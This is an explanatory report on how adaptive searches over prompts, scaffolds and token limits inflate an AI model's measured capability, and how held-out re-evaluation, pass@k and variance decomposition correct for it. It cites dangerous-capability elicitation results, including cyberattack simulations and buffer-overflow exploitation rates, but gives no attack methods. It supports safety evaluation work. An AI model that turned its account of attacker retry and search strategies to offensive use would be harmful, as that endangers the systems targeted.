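# Held-out re-evaluation of AI configurations chosen by adaptive capability search

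## How a capability search inflates the score of its winner

Held-out re-evaluation means measuring an AI system again, on tasks or runs that weren't used to choose its setup. Evaluators need it because the winning score in a search is, on average, too high. Statisticians have known about this effect for decades, and it occurs even when nobody cheats and the test is well built. It has become a practical problem in AI because evaluators now try many setups for a single model before reporting what it can do, and governments and developers rely on those reports to judge how dangerous the model is.

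### The parts of an agent test

An agent test gives a language model a job, lets it act, and checks the result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The model receives a request and some tools, then works through the booking step by step. A grader, in this case a piece of code, then checks the database for a reservation. If there isn't one, the model gets no credit, even if its final message says the flight is booked.

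That booking is one task, meaning a single problem with a defined starting point and success criterion. Evaluators score a capability on a set of tasks called a suite. A customer-service suite, for example, might mix refunds, cancellations and escalations. A model by itself only produces text. A scaffold (or harness) is the program around the model that lets it take steps, call tools and keep notes. The configuration is everything that evaluators set around a fixed model for a test: the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, and the limits on steps, attempts and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

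A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one attempt by one configuration at one task. Runs vary because models choose their words partly at random, so the same configuration can book a flight in the morning and fail at the same task in the afternoon with nothing changed. The randomness comes from the seed. Some systems don't let evaluators set the seed, so this report uses "fresh seeds" to mean any new independent runs. One run yields only a pass or a fail, whether the task's true success rate is 90% or 50%.

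### Why evaluators search at all

A poor configuration makes a model look weaker than it is. That error is serious when the capability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, because someone with a better setup may later get more out of the same model. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, the attempt to bring out a model's best performance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this in all its main risk areas. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include better prompts, access to a command line, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. AISI cites research estimating that the gains are comparable to multiplying training compute by five to twenty. The EU's AI Code of Practice calls for signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art, as summarised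 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

Raising the token limit per attempt can be enough to change a result. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. For one recent model, raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

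The choice of scaffold can matter as much. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant questions. On the harder questions, the accuracy of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, varied by 28 points depending on the scaffold. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because this figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault (counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points) and because one of the scaffolds had a different set of tools.

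Many other choices barely affect the score. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as a plain rerun, though particular pairings of model and harness were exceptions. Liu and Han also cite an earlier comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A realistic search probably includes a few broken setups, where a repair brings a large and real gain, and many working setups so close in quality that luck determines which of them scores highest.

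### The search loop

An adaptive search tries configurations one after another, using earlier scores to choose the next one. Hu and Tang (2026) analyse the simplest form of this search in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

1. The evaluator scores a starting configuration on the suite. This is the incumbent.
2. A proposer, either an engineer or a language model, looks at some of the incumbent's failures and writes one or more variations.
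3. The evaluator scores the variations on the same tasks.
4. If the best variation beats the incumbent, it becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise the old one stays. The loop goes back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Automated searches can be large. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent read the code, scores and logs of all earlier candidates and use them to write new harnesses, typically about 60 over 20 rounds. This search keeps every candidate available rather than only the current best, but scores still guide it. Scores also guide an engineer who adjusts a prompt by hand for two weeks, usually without counting the attempts.

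Scores in such a search both guide the next proposals and determine which scaffold is selected at the end, a distinction central to *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026). In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that when a search reuses a benchmark item, the item becomes part of the process that picks what gets reported, as well as measuring performance.

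### Twenty coins

Suppose an evaluator tries twenty configurations on a suite of 40 tasks, with one run per task, and that all twenty are equally good: each has a 50% chance of passing each task. The evaluator is in effect tossing twenty coins 40 times each. The standard error of one configuration's score, the typical distance between the score and the truth, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079, or 7.9 points.

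A single configuration has about a 4% chance of passing 26 or more tasks. Among twenty configurations, the chance that at least one does so is about 56%.

The expected maximum of twenty draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is 1.87, according to a University of Washington table. On average, the best of the twenty scores is therefore about 1.87 × 7.9 = 14.8 points too high, or about 65%, though none of the twenty configurations is better than 50%. This is the winner's curse, the tendency of the best of several noisy scores to exceed the true value of what it measures. Picking the largest score introduces this bias, even though each score is unbiased on its own.

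For K configurations and n tasks, the same calculation gives an expected best score of 50% plus √(0.25/n) times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. That maximum is 2.25 for 50 configurations and 2.51 for 100, half the expected ranges that Cook (2026) computes in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*.

| Configurations tried | 20 tasks | 40 tasks | 160 tasks | 400 tasks |
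|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 59% | 55% | 53% |
| 10 | 67% | 62% | 56% | 54% |
| 20 | 71% | 65% | 57% | 55% |
| 50 | 75% | 68% | 59% | 56% |
| 100 | 78% | 70% | 60% | 56% |

*Expected score of the best configuration when every configuration truly passes 50% of the time (normal approximation, one run per task).*

The number of tasks affects the inflation more than the number of configurations tried does. On a 40-task suite, trying 100 configurations instead of 20 adds only 5 points to the inflation, while expanding the suite to 160 tasks halves the inflation. On a 20-task suite, trying just five configurations inflates the winner's score by 13 points.

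Real configurations differ in their true scores, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang borrow a formula from animal breeding to estimate that part. If true scores vary between configurations with standard deviation *s*, and the noise in each score has standard deviation *e*, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average is *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²). If true scores on the 40-task suite are spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner scores about 67% but has a true score of about 55%, so its measured score is still more than 12 points too high. The best of the twenty configurations has a true score of about 59%. The 4-point gap between it and the chosen configuration is the selection loss, which measuring the winner again cannot recover.

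Ordinary error bars don't correct for this inflation, because they are calculated as if the evaluator had chosen the configuration before seeing any scores. With twenty equal candidates and normal noise, a standard 90% confidence interval around the winner's score contains the true value with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a contest with no real differences between candidates, and the intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time. This rate rose to 78% when the differences were moderate and to 89%, close to the intended 90%, when the best candidate was much better than the others.

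In the coin example, all the luck is run noise, which is variation between repeated runs of one configuration on one task. Real searches have a second source of luck, task-specific fit, where a configuration does better on the search's tasks than its average performance and the tasks' difficulty would predict.

### What adaptivity adds

The evaluator with the coins could have tossed them all before looking at any result. In an adaptive search, each result influences what is tried next, so a lucky score affects the rest of the search as well as the final report.

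An inflated score can block better challengers. Suppose an incumbent with a true pass rate of 50% scores 26 out of 40, and the search keeps that score without repeating the runs. A challenger with a true pass rate of 60% needs at least 27 passes to replace it, which happens about 21% of the time. If the incumbent had scored 20, as its true rate predicts, the challenger would have won about 87% of the time. Hu and Tang call this mechanism lock-in, because an incumbent's lucky score makes it harder for later candidates to replace it unless they are lucky too. How much lock-in hurts in practice is unsettled. In their experiments, language models rewrote their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks, and the pattern of accepted changes was consistent with lock-in. But drawing new selection items in every round, which prevents a lucky score from carrying over, did not raise the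 final gain in the one setting where they tried it. An inflated incumbent score also keeps out some bad changes.

Many of the changes a search tries are bad. The first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the incumbent. A loop that keeps whatever scores better will therefore accept some harmful changes by luck. If the noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of 8 points and a change lowers the true score by 8 points, the loop accepts the change about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages about 4 points.

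The proposer also builds on whatever the loop has accepted. If a configuration wins by luck, the next variations are based on it, so the search spends its remaining runs on similar configurations and luck has more chances to raise their scores. Unlike with the coins, the number of configurations no longer determines the inflation after several rounds. Hu and Tang could measure the accumulated inflation only on separate items. With 16 selection items, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high.

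A small experiment outside language models shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of adaptivity. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) studies reward functions for training agents. When the experimenters re-scored the finalists on fresh seeds, all three from an adaptive search scored lower than before, and all three from a random search scored higher. A winner's curse predicts the fall but not the rise, and the paper gives the difference between the two sets of seeds as a competing explanation.

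### Measuring the winner again

The winner's search score is the score it earned in the runs used to choose it. The basic remedy is to freeze the winner's prompt, scaffold, tools and limits, then run it on material the search did not use to get a confirmation score. This material can be fresh seeds on the old tasks or, better, held-out tasks that neither the search nor the people steering it have used. Lee and colleagues do this by showing their coding agent results only from a "search set", and the test set is not used until the search is over.

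In the twenty-coin example, re-measuring the winner on new runs removes the bias entirely. The winner scored 65% through luck in its original 40 runs, and that luck does not carry over, so 40 new runs give 50% on average. The standard error is still 7.9 points, so a confirmation score of 42% or 58% would be unremarkable. A single re-measurement on a small suite is therefore unbiased but imprecise.

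The re-evaluation must also measure a single configuration. If an evaluator re-scores three finalists and reports the best result, that result is again subject to the winner's curse. This happened in the reward-function experiment, where the re-scoring was also used to pick the winner from each set of three, so the new figure is labeled a selection score too.

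## Which quantity the second measurement should estimate

A confirmation score is an unbiased estimate of one particular quantity, and people who read evaluations often have a different one in mind. After a search, four success rates are easy to confuse:

- The suite rate is how often the chosen configuration succeeds on these exact tasks, averaged over endlessly many runs.
- The general rate is how often the chosen configuration would succeed on further tasks of the same kind.
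- The best-tried rate is the success rate of whichever configuration in the search is truly the best, which may not be the one that won.
- The attainable rate is what a more skilled or better-funded searcher could reach with the same model.

The confirmation score estimates the suite rate if the evaluator reruns the search's own tasks with fresh seeds, and the general rate if the tasks are held out. It never estimates the best-tried rate or the attainable rate, because it comes from runs of one configuration and those rates may belong to a different one.

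### These tasks, or tasks like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, calls the suite rate "benchmark accuracy" and the general rate "generalized accuracy". The general rate needs wider error bars because a different draw of tasks would have given a different score. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*.

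Suppose a large pool of tasks is half easy and half hard. A configuration passes the easy ones 90% of the time and the hard ones 10% of the time, and the evaluator's 40 tasks happen to include 20 of each. With one run per task, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points for the suite rate (the pass rate on those 40 tasks) and 7.9 points for the general rate (the pass rate across the whole pool). Ten runs per task cut the error to 1.5 points for the suite rate but only to 6.5 for the general rate, because repeating a task gives no information about tasks outside the suite.

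The two rates can also differ in value after a search. If the search has adapted the winner to the 40 tasks it used, the suite rate is higher than the general rate, and rerunning those tasks will not reveal the gap, however many times it is done.

Even the general rate covers only tasks of the same kind. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a system that answers 60% of a standardised set of cybersecurity questions. Evaluators can expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from a standardised set. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make the same point with the example of testing whether a man can spot forged Ming vases. Testing him on Yuan vases is informative only to the extent that the two kinds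 are alike.

### The winner's drop and the selection loss

The winner's drop is the search score minus the confirmation score. It estimates how much of the search score came from luck and, when the confirmation run uses held-out tasks, from task-specific fit. In Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops, the gain on a loop's own selection items exceeded the gain on held-out items by an average of 10.8 points with 16 selection items, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256. Single loops were often further off, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points at 16 items, so an evaluator can't correct a particular result by subtracting the average drop.

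The selection loss is the best-tried rate minus the winner's true rate. It measures how much the evaluator lost by choosing the wrong configuration. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, link it to the winner's curse in randomised experiments, where a manager tests several treatments and deploys the one with the best result. In the terms used here, their identity is:

(search score − winner's true rate) − (search score − best-tried rate) = selection loss

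In the earlier example of twenty configurations with somewhat different true rates, the search score of 67% was about 12 points above the winner's true rate and 8 points above the best configuration's. The 4-point difference between those two true rates is the selection loss.

The drop does not measure selection loss, so a small drop is no evidence that the search chose well. With twenty identical coins, the expected drop is about 15 points, but the evaluator loses nothing because every choice is equally good. If an evaluator picks one of the twenty differing configurations at random, before seeing any scores, the expected drop is zero, but the chosen configuration is on average about 9 points worse than the best of them.

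Evaluators can't calculate the selection loss from a confirmation score, because they haven't re-measured the configurations they rejected. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that plain averages over all the data worked best for choosing a treatment. For predicting how the chosen treatment would perform, choosing on one part of the data and measuring on another worked better when the treatments were similar, while the plain average did well when they were very different. Tasks that an evaluator holds back for confirmation can't help with the choice.

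### Whether safety evaluators should correct downwards

Some evaluators may doubt that they should remove the luck at all when the capability is dangerous. The argument runs as follows:

1. Safety evaluators want to know the most that a capable attacker could get out of the model.
2. Every search falls short of that, because attackers can try things that the evaluators didn't.
3. The winner's true rate is therefore below the rate that matters.
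4. The search score is, on average, above the winner's true rate.
5. So the search score is closer to the rate that matters, or at least errs on the safe side, and replacing it with a lower number makes the report less safe.

Official documents support the first premise. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits developers who sign it to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy of extrapolating from the resources used for elicitation to those of the attackers it has in mind.

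The second premise is also sound. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common software flaw. With another team's new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's capability result is always a lower bound.

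Steps 3 and 4 then hold in most cases, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The luck in a search score is unrelated to how much an attacker could add. By the table in the previous section, an evaluator who tries 50 equally good configurations on 20 tasks gets about 25 points of luck, and one who tries them on 400 tasks gets about 6. An evaluator who tries a single configuration gets none, but has probably missed the most capability. Luck is a bad safety margin because it shrinks as the suite improves and vanishes when nobody searches. In the GPT-4 Turbo case it would also have been far too small.

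Luck isn't a capability either, because an attacker who copies the winning configuration doesn't get the points that came from luck. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Kevin might label one vase correctly by guessing, but that wouldn't show he could do it reliably. They also imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. It could in principle produce any answer a language model gives, but nobody would credit it with the language model's abilities. For the same reason, an evaluator who wants to publish a success rate as a lower bound should use the confirmation score, with its error bars. If all twenty configurations have a true pass rate of 50%, a search score of 65% can't be a lower bound because it is higher than the true rate of every configuration tested.

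The allowance for weak searching should be a separate margin, with its size and reasons stated. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* already requires signatories to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for under-elicitation, and signatories must describe it in their report to the EU's AI Office. An evaluator might report a confirmed rate of 55% and add 20 percentage points because better scaffolds had improved earlier models by about that much. The total of 75% would be higher than the 67% search score, and a reader could dispute the confirmed rate and the margin separately.

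Nobody knows how to set this margin well. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing can't put an upper bound on a capability, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything. Their objection also matters in practice when an evaluator removes the luck from a score and then adds no margin, particularly if the lower score puts the model below a danger threshold. The report could then be more misleading about the risk, even though it would describe the configuration more accurately.

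### What a single success proves

A better argument for the search score is that a solved task shows the model can solve it, whatever its average success rate. Barnett and Thiergart call this conclusive evidence. In tests by the UK's AISI, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It would be odd to dismiss those three successes as luck, because a model doesn't get through a long attack by guessing, as it might with a multiple-choice question. Harding and Sharadin concede that for some harmful capabilities any success may be a concern, so the reliability an evaluator should demand depends on the harm.

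This argument is correct about individual tasks. If the grader is right and the model didn't cheat, a task counts as solved no matter how many configurations the evaluator tried. Evaluators should therefore list every task that at least one configuration solved during the search, and they should not shorten the list because the confirmation score is lower.

However, this argument doesn't justify using the search score. In the coin example, each of the twenty configurations has a 50% chance of passing any given task, so each of the 40 tasks will almost certainly have been solved by at least one of them. The winner's search score of 65% is above its true pass rate of 50% but below the 100% of tasks that some configuration has solved, so it is too low for someone who cares only about whether a task can be solved.

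*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) calls the two ends of this range the ceiling, which is the share of tasks a model solves on at least one attempt, and the floor, which is the share it solves on every attempt. For example, if a model makes four attempts at each of ten tasks and solves nine of them at least once but none every time, its ceiling is 90% and its floor is 0%. The ceiling depends on the number of attempts, so an evaluator who reports it has to state that number.

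### Attackers who can try again

For some attackers the ceiling is close to the number that matters. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, point out that hackers can often tell at once whether an attack has worked, for example because a file decrypts. If they can also start again from the same position, as when they take apart a program on their own computer, one success per task is all they need. The usual score for this situation is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k tries. If each try at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then for that task

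pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

AISI's test suggests a 30% success rate on the industrial simulation. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent tries would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the target locks the account or blocks the address after a failure, the attacker gets only one try, and the right figure is 30%.

Evaluators can't work out pass@k from an average pass rate. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) defines pass@k for each question separately and then averages, which can give a different result from averaging the pass rates first. A configuration that passes every task half the time has an average pass rate of 50% and a pass@5 of 97%. One that always passes half the tasks and never passes the rest has the same average pass rate, but its pass@5 is only 50%.

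To estimate pass@k, Wei and colleagues ran each task more than k times and calculated how often a random set of k of those runs would contain a success. With m runs, of which c succeeded, the estimate is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Three successes in 12 runs give a pass@5 of 84%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the simpler formula gives 76%, which is too low on average.

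It is hard to show that attackers will fail when they can retry many times. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that after 128 tries with no success, the true success rate could still be about 2.3%. At that rate, someone with 100 tries would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

The choice of k changes the result, and evaluators choose different values. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI used 12 tries in its report on the o3 and o4-mini models, Anthropic used 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the UK and US government institutes used 10 for OpenAI's o1. The Future of Life Institute also found results reported as pass@5 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Pass@5 is harder to defend for these risks, because a user who can't tell which of five laboratory protocols works doesn't get the full benefit of five tries.

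Using pass@k doesn't remove the winner's curse. The measurement should include repeated tries within each task, because an attacker can make them too. But an evaluator who compares twenty configurations by pass@5 and keeps the highest has still selected partly for luck, and needs to run the winner again with five new tries per task. The search should also use the score that the evaluator intends to confirm. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own successful runs, which changes the model as well as its setup, longer training raised pass@1 on the practice tasks but lowered pass@k at larger k, because the model's attempts had become more alike.

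### Attackers who search on the target

An attacker who can retry can also change the configuration between tries. Wei and colleagues tested this on 36 hacking puzzles from a high-school competition. After each failure, the model read the record of its attempt and its own earlier revisions, then rewrote the prompt for that puzzle and tried again. This solved more puzzles than the same number of plain retries. Their best method used less than $36 of computing time and raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the 58% baseline. Part of that improvement arises because the method had many tries at each puzzle and the baseline had one.

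Each puzzle here ends up with its own winning prompt, so there is no single prompt to re-evaluate. The tries also aren't independent, so neither pass@k formula applies. The evaluator can confirm the procedure by running it from the beginning on each held-out task and counting the tasks it solves within its budget. Searching on a held-out task is legitimate here because the attacker would do the same to a real target.

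Other attackers practise on copies and then get one chance at the real system. Zhang and colleagues define the matching quantity for a search with budget B:

θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B; D))]

Here D is the set of practice tasks, â is the configuration that the search returns, W is a new task, and μ is the success rate of â on W. The average is over practice sets, new tasks, and the randomness in the search. Confirming one frozen winner gives one draw from this average. The evaluator has to repeat the search to find out how much the result depends on a lucky search.

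| What the attacker can do | Score to confirm | What to freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Try once | pass@1 | The configuration |
| Reset, retry and recognise success | pass@k | The configuration, k, the success check and the stopping rule |
| Revise the configuration after each failure on the target | Share of tasks solved within the budget | The search procedure: starting configuration, proposer, budget and success check |
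| Practise on other tasks, then try once | Average pass@1 of the winners of repeated searches | The search procedure and the way of drawing practice tasks |

Freezing a procedure also restricts the people running it. If an engineer sees the search fail on several held-out tasks and gives the proposer a hint, the evaluator is measuring a new procedure that was designed partly using those tasks. The proposer can keep notes from earlier searches in its memory only if they were part of the frozen starting point and the attacker could plausibly have something similar.

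## What fresh seeds remove and what only fresh tasks remove

Rerunning the frozen winner on the search's own tasks is usually easier than finding held-out tasks, because good tasks are hard to write. But rerunning removes only part of the inflation in the winner's score. How much it removes depends on how much of the winner's luck came from run noise and how much from task-specific fit.

### The parts of a score

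Give each run a result of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The result of run *r* by configuration *c* on task *i* is a sum of four parts:

result = μ(c) + d(i) + f(c, i) + e(c, i, r)

- μ(c) is the configuration's true mean, its pass rate over all tasks of this kind.
- d(i) is shared difficulty, the amount by which task *i* is easier or harder than average for every configuration.
- f(c, i) is task-specific fit, the amount by which this configuration does better on this task than μ(c) and d(i) predict.
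- e(c, i, r) is run noise, the gap between this run and the configuration's average on this task.

Suppose a configuration has a true mean pass rate of 55% and a certain task is 20 points easier than average. Its predicted pass rate on that task is then 75%. If it actually passes 90% of the time, its fit to that task is +15 points.

The run noise on a task with pass probability p has variance p(1 − p). This variance is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 90%, and zero when the configuration always passes. Below, "run variance" means the average of p(1 − p) over tasks.

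With n tasks and m runs on each, the part of the variance in a score that belongs to one configuration alone is

V = (fit variance)/n + (run variance)/(nm).

Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both. Shared difficulty is not one of the terms because an easy suite raises every configuration's score by the same amount, which doesn't affect which one wins. This holds only if every configuration is tested on the same tasks with the same weights, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) points out for comparisons of this kind. Shared difficulty no longer cancels out when evaluators save money by testing some candidates on only a subset of the tasks.

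For K equally good configurations, the expected inflation is again the standard error, now √V, times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. On average, run noise and fit contribute to this inflation in proportion to their shares of V. Fresh seeds on the same tasks remove only the run-noise part, while fresh tasks remove both parts.

### An illustrative example

Take a fit variance of 0.03, a run variance of 0.12 and a difficulty variance of 0.10. These numbers are invented, but they add up to 0.25, as they must for a pass-or-fail result with a 50% average. With 20 equally good configurations, 40 tasks and one run per task, the inflation is

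1.867 × √((0.03 + 0.12)/40) = 0.114, or 11.4 points.

Run noise makes up four fifths of the variance, so fresh seeds remove 9.1 points of inflation and leave 2.3. The coin example gave 14.8 points because all of its variance was run noise. The inflation would also be 14.8 points here if each configuration had its own random set of 40 tasks, since task difficulty would no longer cancel out across configurations.

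| Runs per task in the search | Total inflation | Removed by fresh seeds | Left for fresh tasks to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| No limit | 5.1 | 0 | 5.1 |

*Illustrative example, in percentage points, rounded so that the parts add up to the total.*

More runs per task during the search reduce the total inflation in the winner's score but increase the part that comes from fit. With one run per task, the winner is mostly determined by lucky runs, so its fit is only a little better than average. Averaging over many runs removes that luck. The scores of equally good configurations then differ only in fit, and the search picks the one that happens to suit these 40 tasks best.

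Getting a similar score when rerunning the same tasks is therefore weak evidence that the score isn't inflated. After a search with 20 runs per task, a rerun would lower the winner's score by about 1 point on average and leave it nearly 5 points too high.

The extra runs are still useful when the configurations really differ. If their true means have a standard deviation of 5 points, going from one run per task to five raises the winner's expected true mean from 5.9 to 7.5 points above the average configuration and cuts the inflation in its score from 8.9 to 4.1 points. The part of the inflation that comes from fit to the particular tasks, which fresh seeds don't remove, grows only from 1.8 to 2.3 points.

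The true remainder can be larger than the table suggests, because the formula models fit to the search's tasks as chance, while the proposer in an adaptive search aims its changes at particular failures. For example, a hint about an odd file format may help with one task and no others. Such a change improves the score on the search's tasks without any luck, so fresh seeds remove none of that gain.

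### Estimating run noise and fit

Two or more runs per task are enough to separate run variance from task variance. For each configuration and task, let p̂ be the share of the m runs that passed. The average of m/(m − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂) over tasks is an unbiased estimate of the run variance. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to study coding problems.

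To estimate fit, take two configurations, A and B, and subtract their pass shares task by task. Shared difficulty drops out, and what remains varies across tasks with a variance of twice (fit variance + run variance/m). So

fit variance = ½ × Var(p̂_A − p̂_B) − (run variance)/m.

The subtraction at the end is essential. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) tested a similar correction for pairs of models, using five answers per question from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without the correction, the estimate of the quantity corresponding to fit was off by about 70%, even when the simulated test had 2,000 questions. Wang also warns against estimating run noise from the spread of a few whole-suite scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, that estimate had about 500 times the variance of an estimate built question by question.

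In Wang's comparisons between models on MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from run noise, after shared difficulty had cancelled. The ratio of variances was therefore typically less than the quarter used in the example above. When two training runs from the same checkpoint were compared on software bugs, the ratio of standard errors was about one sixth. With a ratio that low, fresh seeds would remove about 97% of the inflation from a search with one run per task.

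But Wang compared models, and a capability search compares configurations of one model. Two wordings of a prompt may be as similar as two neighbouring checkpoints, but two scaffolds may differ more. Hardy and colleagues analysed about 31,000 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. Pooling nine of those benchmarks, they estimated an 84% probability that results on individual tasks depend more on the scaffold than on the model. A scaffold could change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score, as fit does. Their data rarely include repeated runs of the same model and scaffold on the same task, so the analysis can't fully separate fit from run noise. An evaluator therefore has to measure the ratio on the configurations in the search.

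Repeated runs help more when comparing models on the same questions than when estimating one model's general success rate, which mostly explains why published advice about them can look contradictory. Zhou and colleagues estimated general rates, where variation in question difficulty counts as error. They ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and concluded that unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%. Wang compared models on the same questions, where difficulty cancels, and found that averaging over repeated runs can make much smaller differences detectable. In the illustrative example, unlimited runs would cut the variance of a single score by a factor of 1.9, but the variance relevant to comparing configurations by a factor of 5.

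Repeated runs should never be counted as extra tasks. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all 495 runs of a model into one sample, the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds, at two settings each, ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Squaring that median and multiplying by the number of tasks gives a run variance of 0.11, close to the 0.12 in the example. The lowest and highest standard deviations give about 0.02 and 0.16.

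The standard deviation between runs is only 1.5 points because each run's score is averaged over 500 tasks. With the same per-task variance, a 40-task suite would have a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent. By the same calculation, a 40-task suite would need about 110 runs per agent.

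Scores on smaller suites vary more. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a project that trains open agents, two evaluations of the same model differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on one with 50 tasks. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up software, the suite scores of eight agents had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds, while an agent's reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. Scores on individual tasks can vary much more, as in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

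Some tests have very little run noise. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop-computer tasks five times each and got the same score every time on 48 of them. If only full successes count, the run variance is about 0.008, less than a tenth of the median on SWE-bench Verified. Fresh seeds would hardly change the winner's score on such a suite, so almost any inflation would have to come from fit to the particular tasks.

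A steady average can also hide unstable tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model's scores over five identical runs had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point index, but its result on 16 of the 32 test cases changed between pass and fail across runs. Tests with the same average score can also differ in how much of their variation is run noise. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent on individual questions about reading small tables than on those about logical fallacies, but their average performance varied more across the table questions.

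Run noise affects confirmation scores too. In *CHART*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) searched for a good system prompt for a shopping agent, then scored the winner once on a separate test set and got 51.5%. The same agent and prompt averaged 45.0% over eight runs on that test set. The search hadn't used those questions, so the first result was a valid held-out score that was high by chance.

### A resolution band for harness searches

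*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) reports run noise for the kind of search this report covers. The benchmark gives a language model a simple starting harness and a limited number of test runs, and asks it to write a better harness. It scores the new harness on held-out tasks by normalised gain, which is the share of the gap between the starting harness's score and 100% that the new harness closes.

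To find the smallest difference the benchmark can detect, they scored the same harness twice on the same tasks and took the median discrepancy. They then rescaled it to match their held-out scores, which average three runs per task. They call the result a resolution band and treat smaller differences as unresolved.

| Benchmark | Held-out tasks | Resolution band (normalised gain) | In points of raw score |
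|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 99 | ±0.045 | 3.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 66 | ±0.066 | 3.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 36 | ±0.054 | 4.1 |
| GAIA | 66 | ±0.035 | 3.5 |

*Bands from Ursekar and colleagues; the last column multiplies each band by the starting harness's distance from 100%.*

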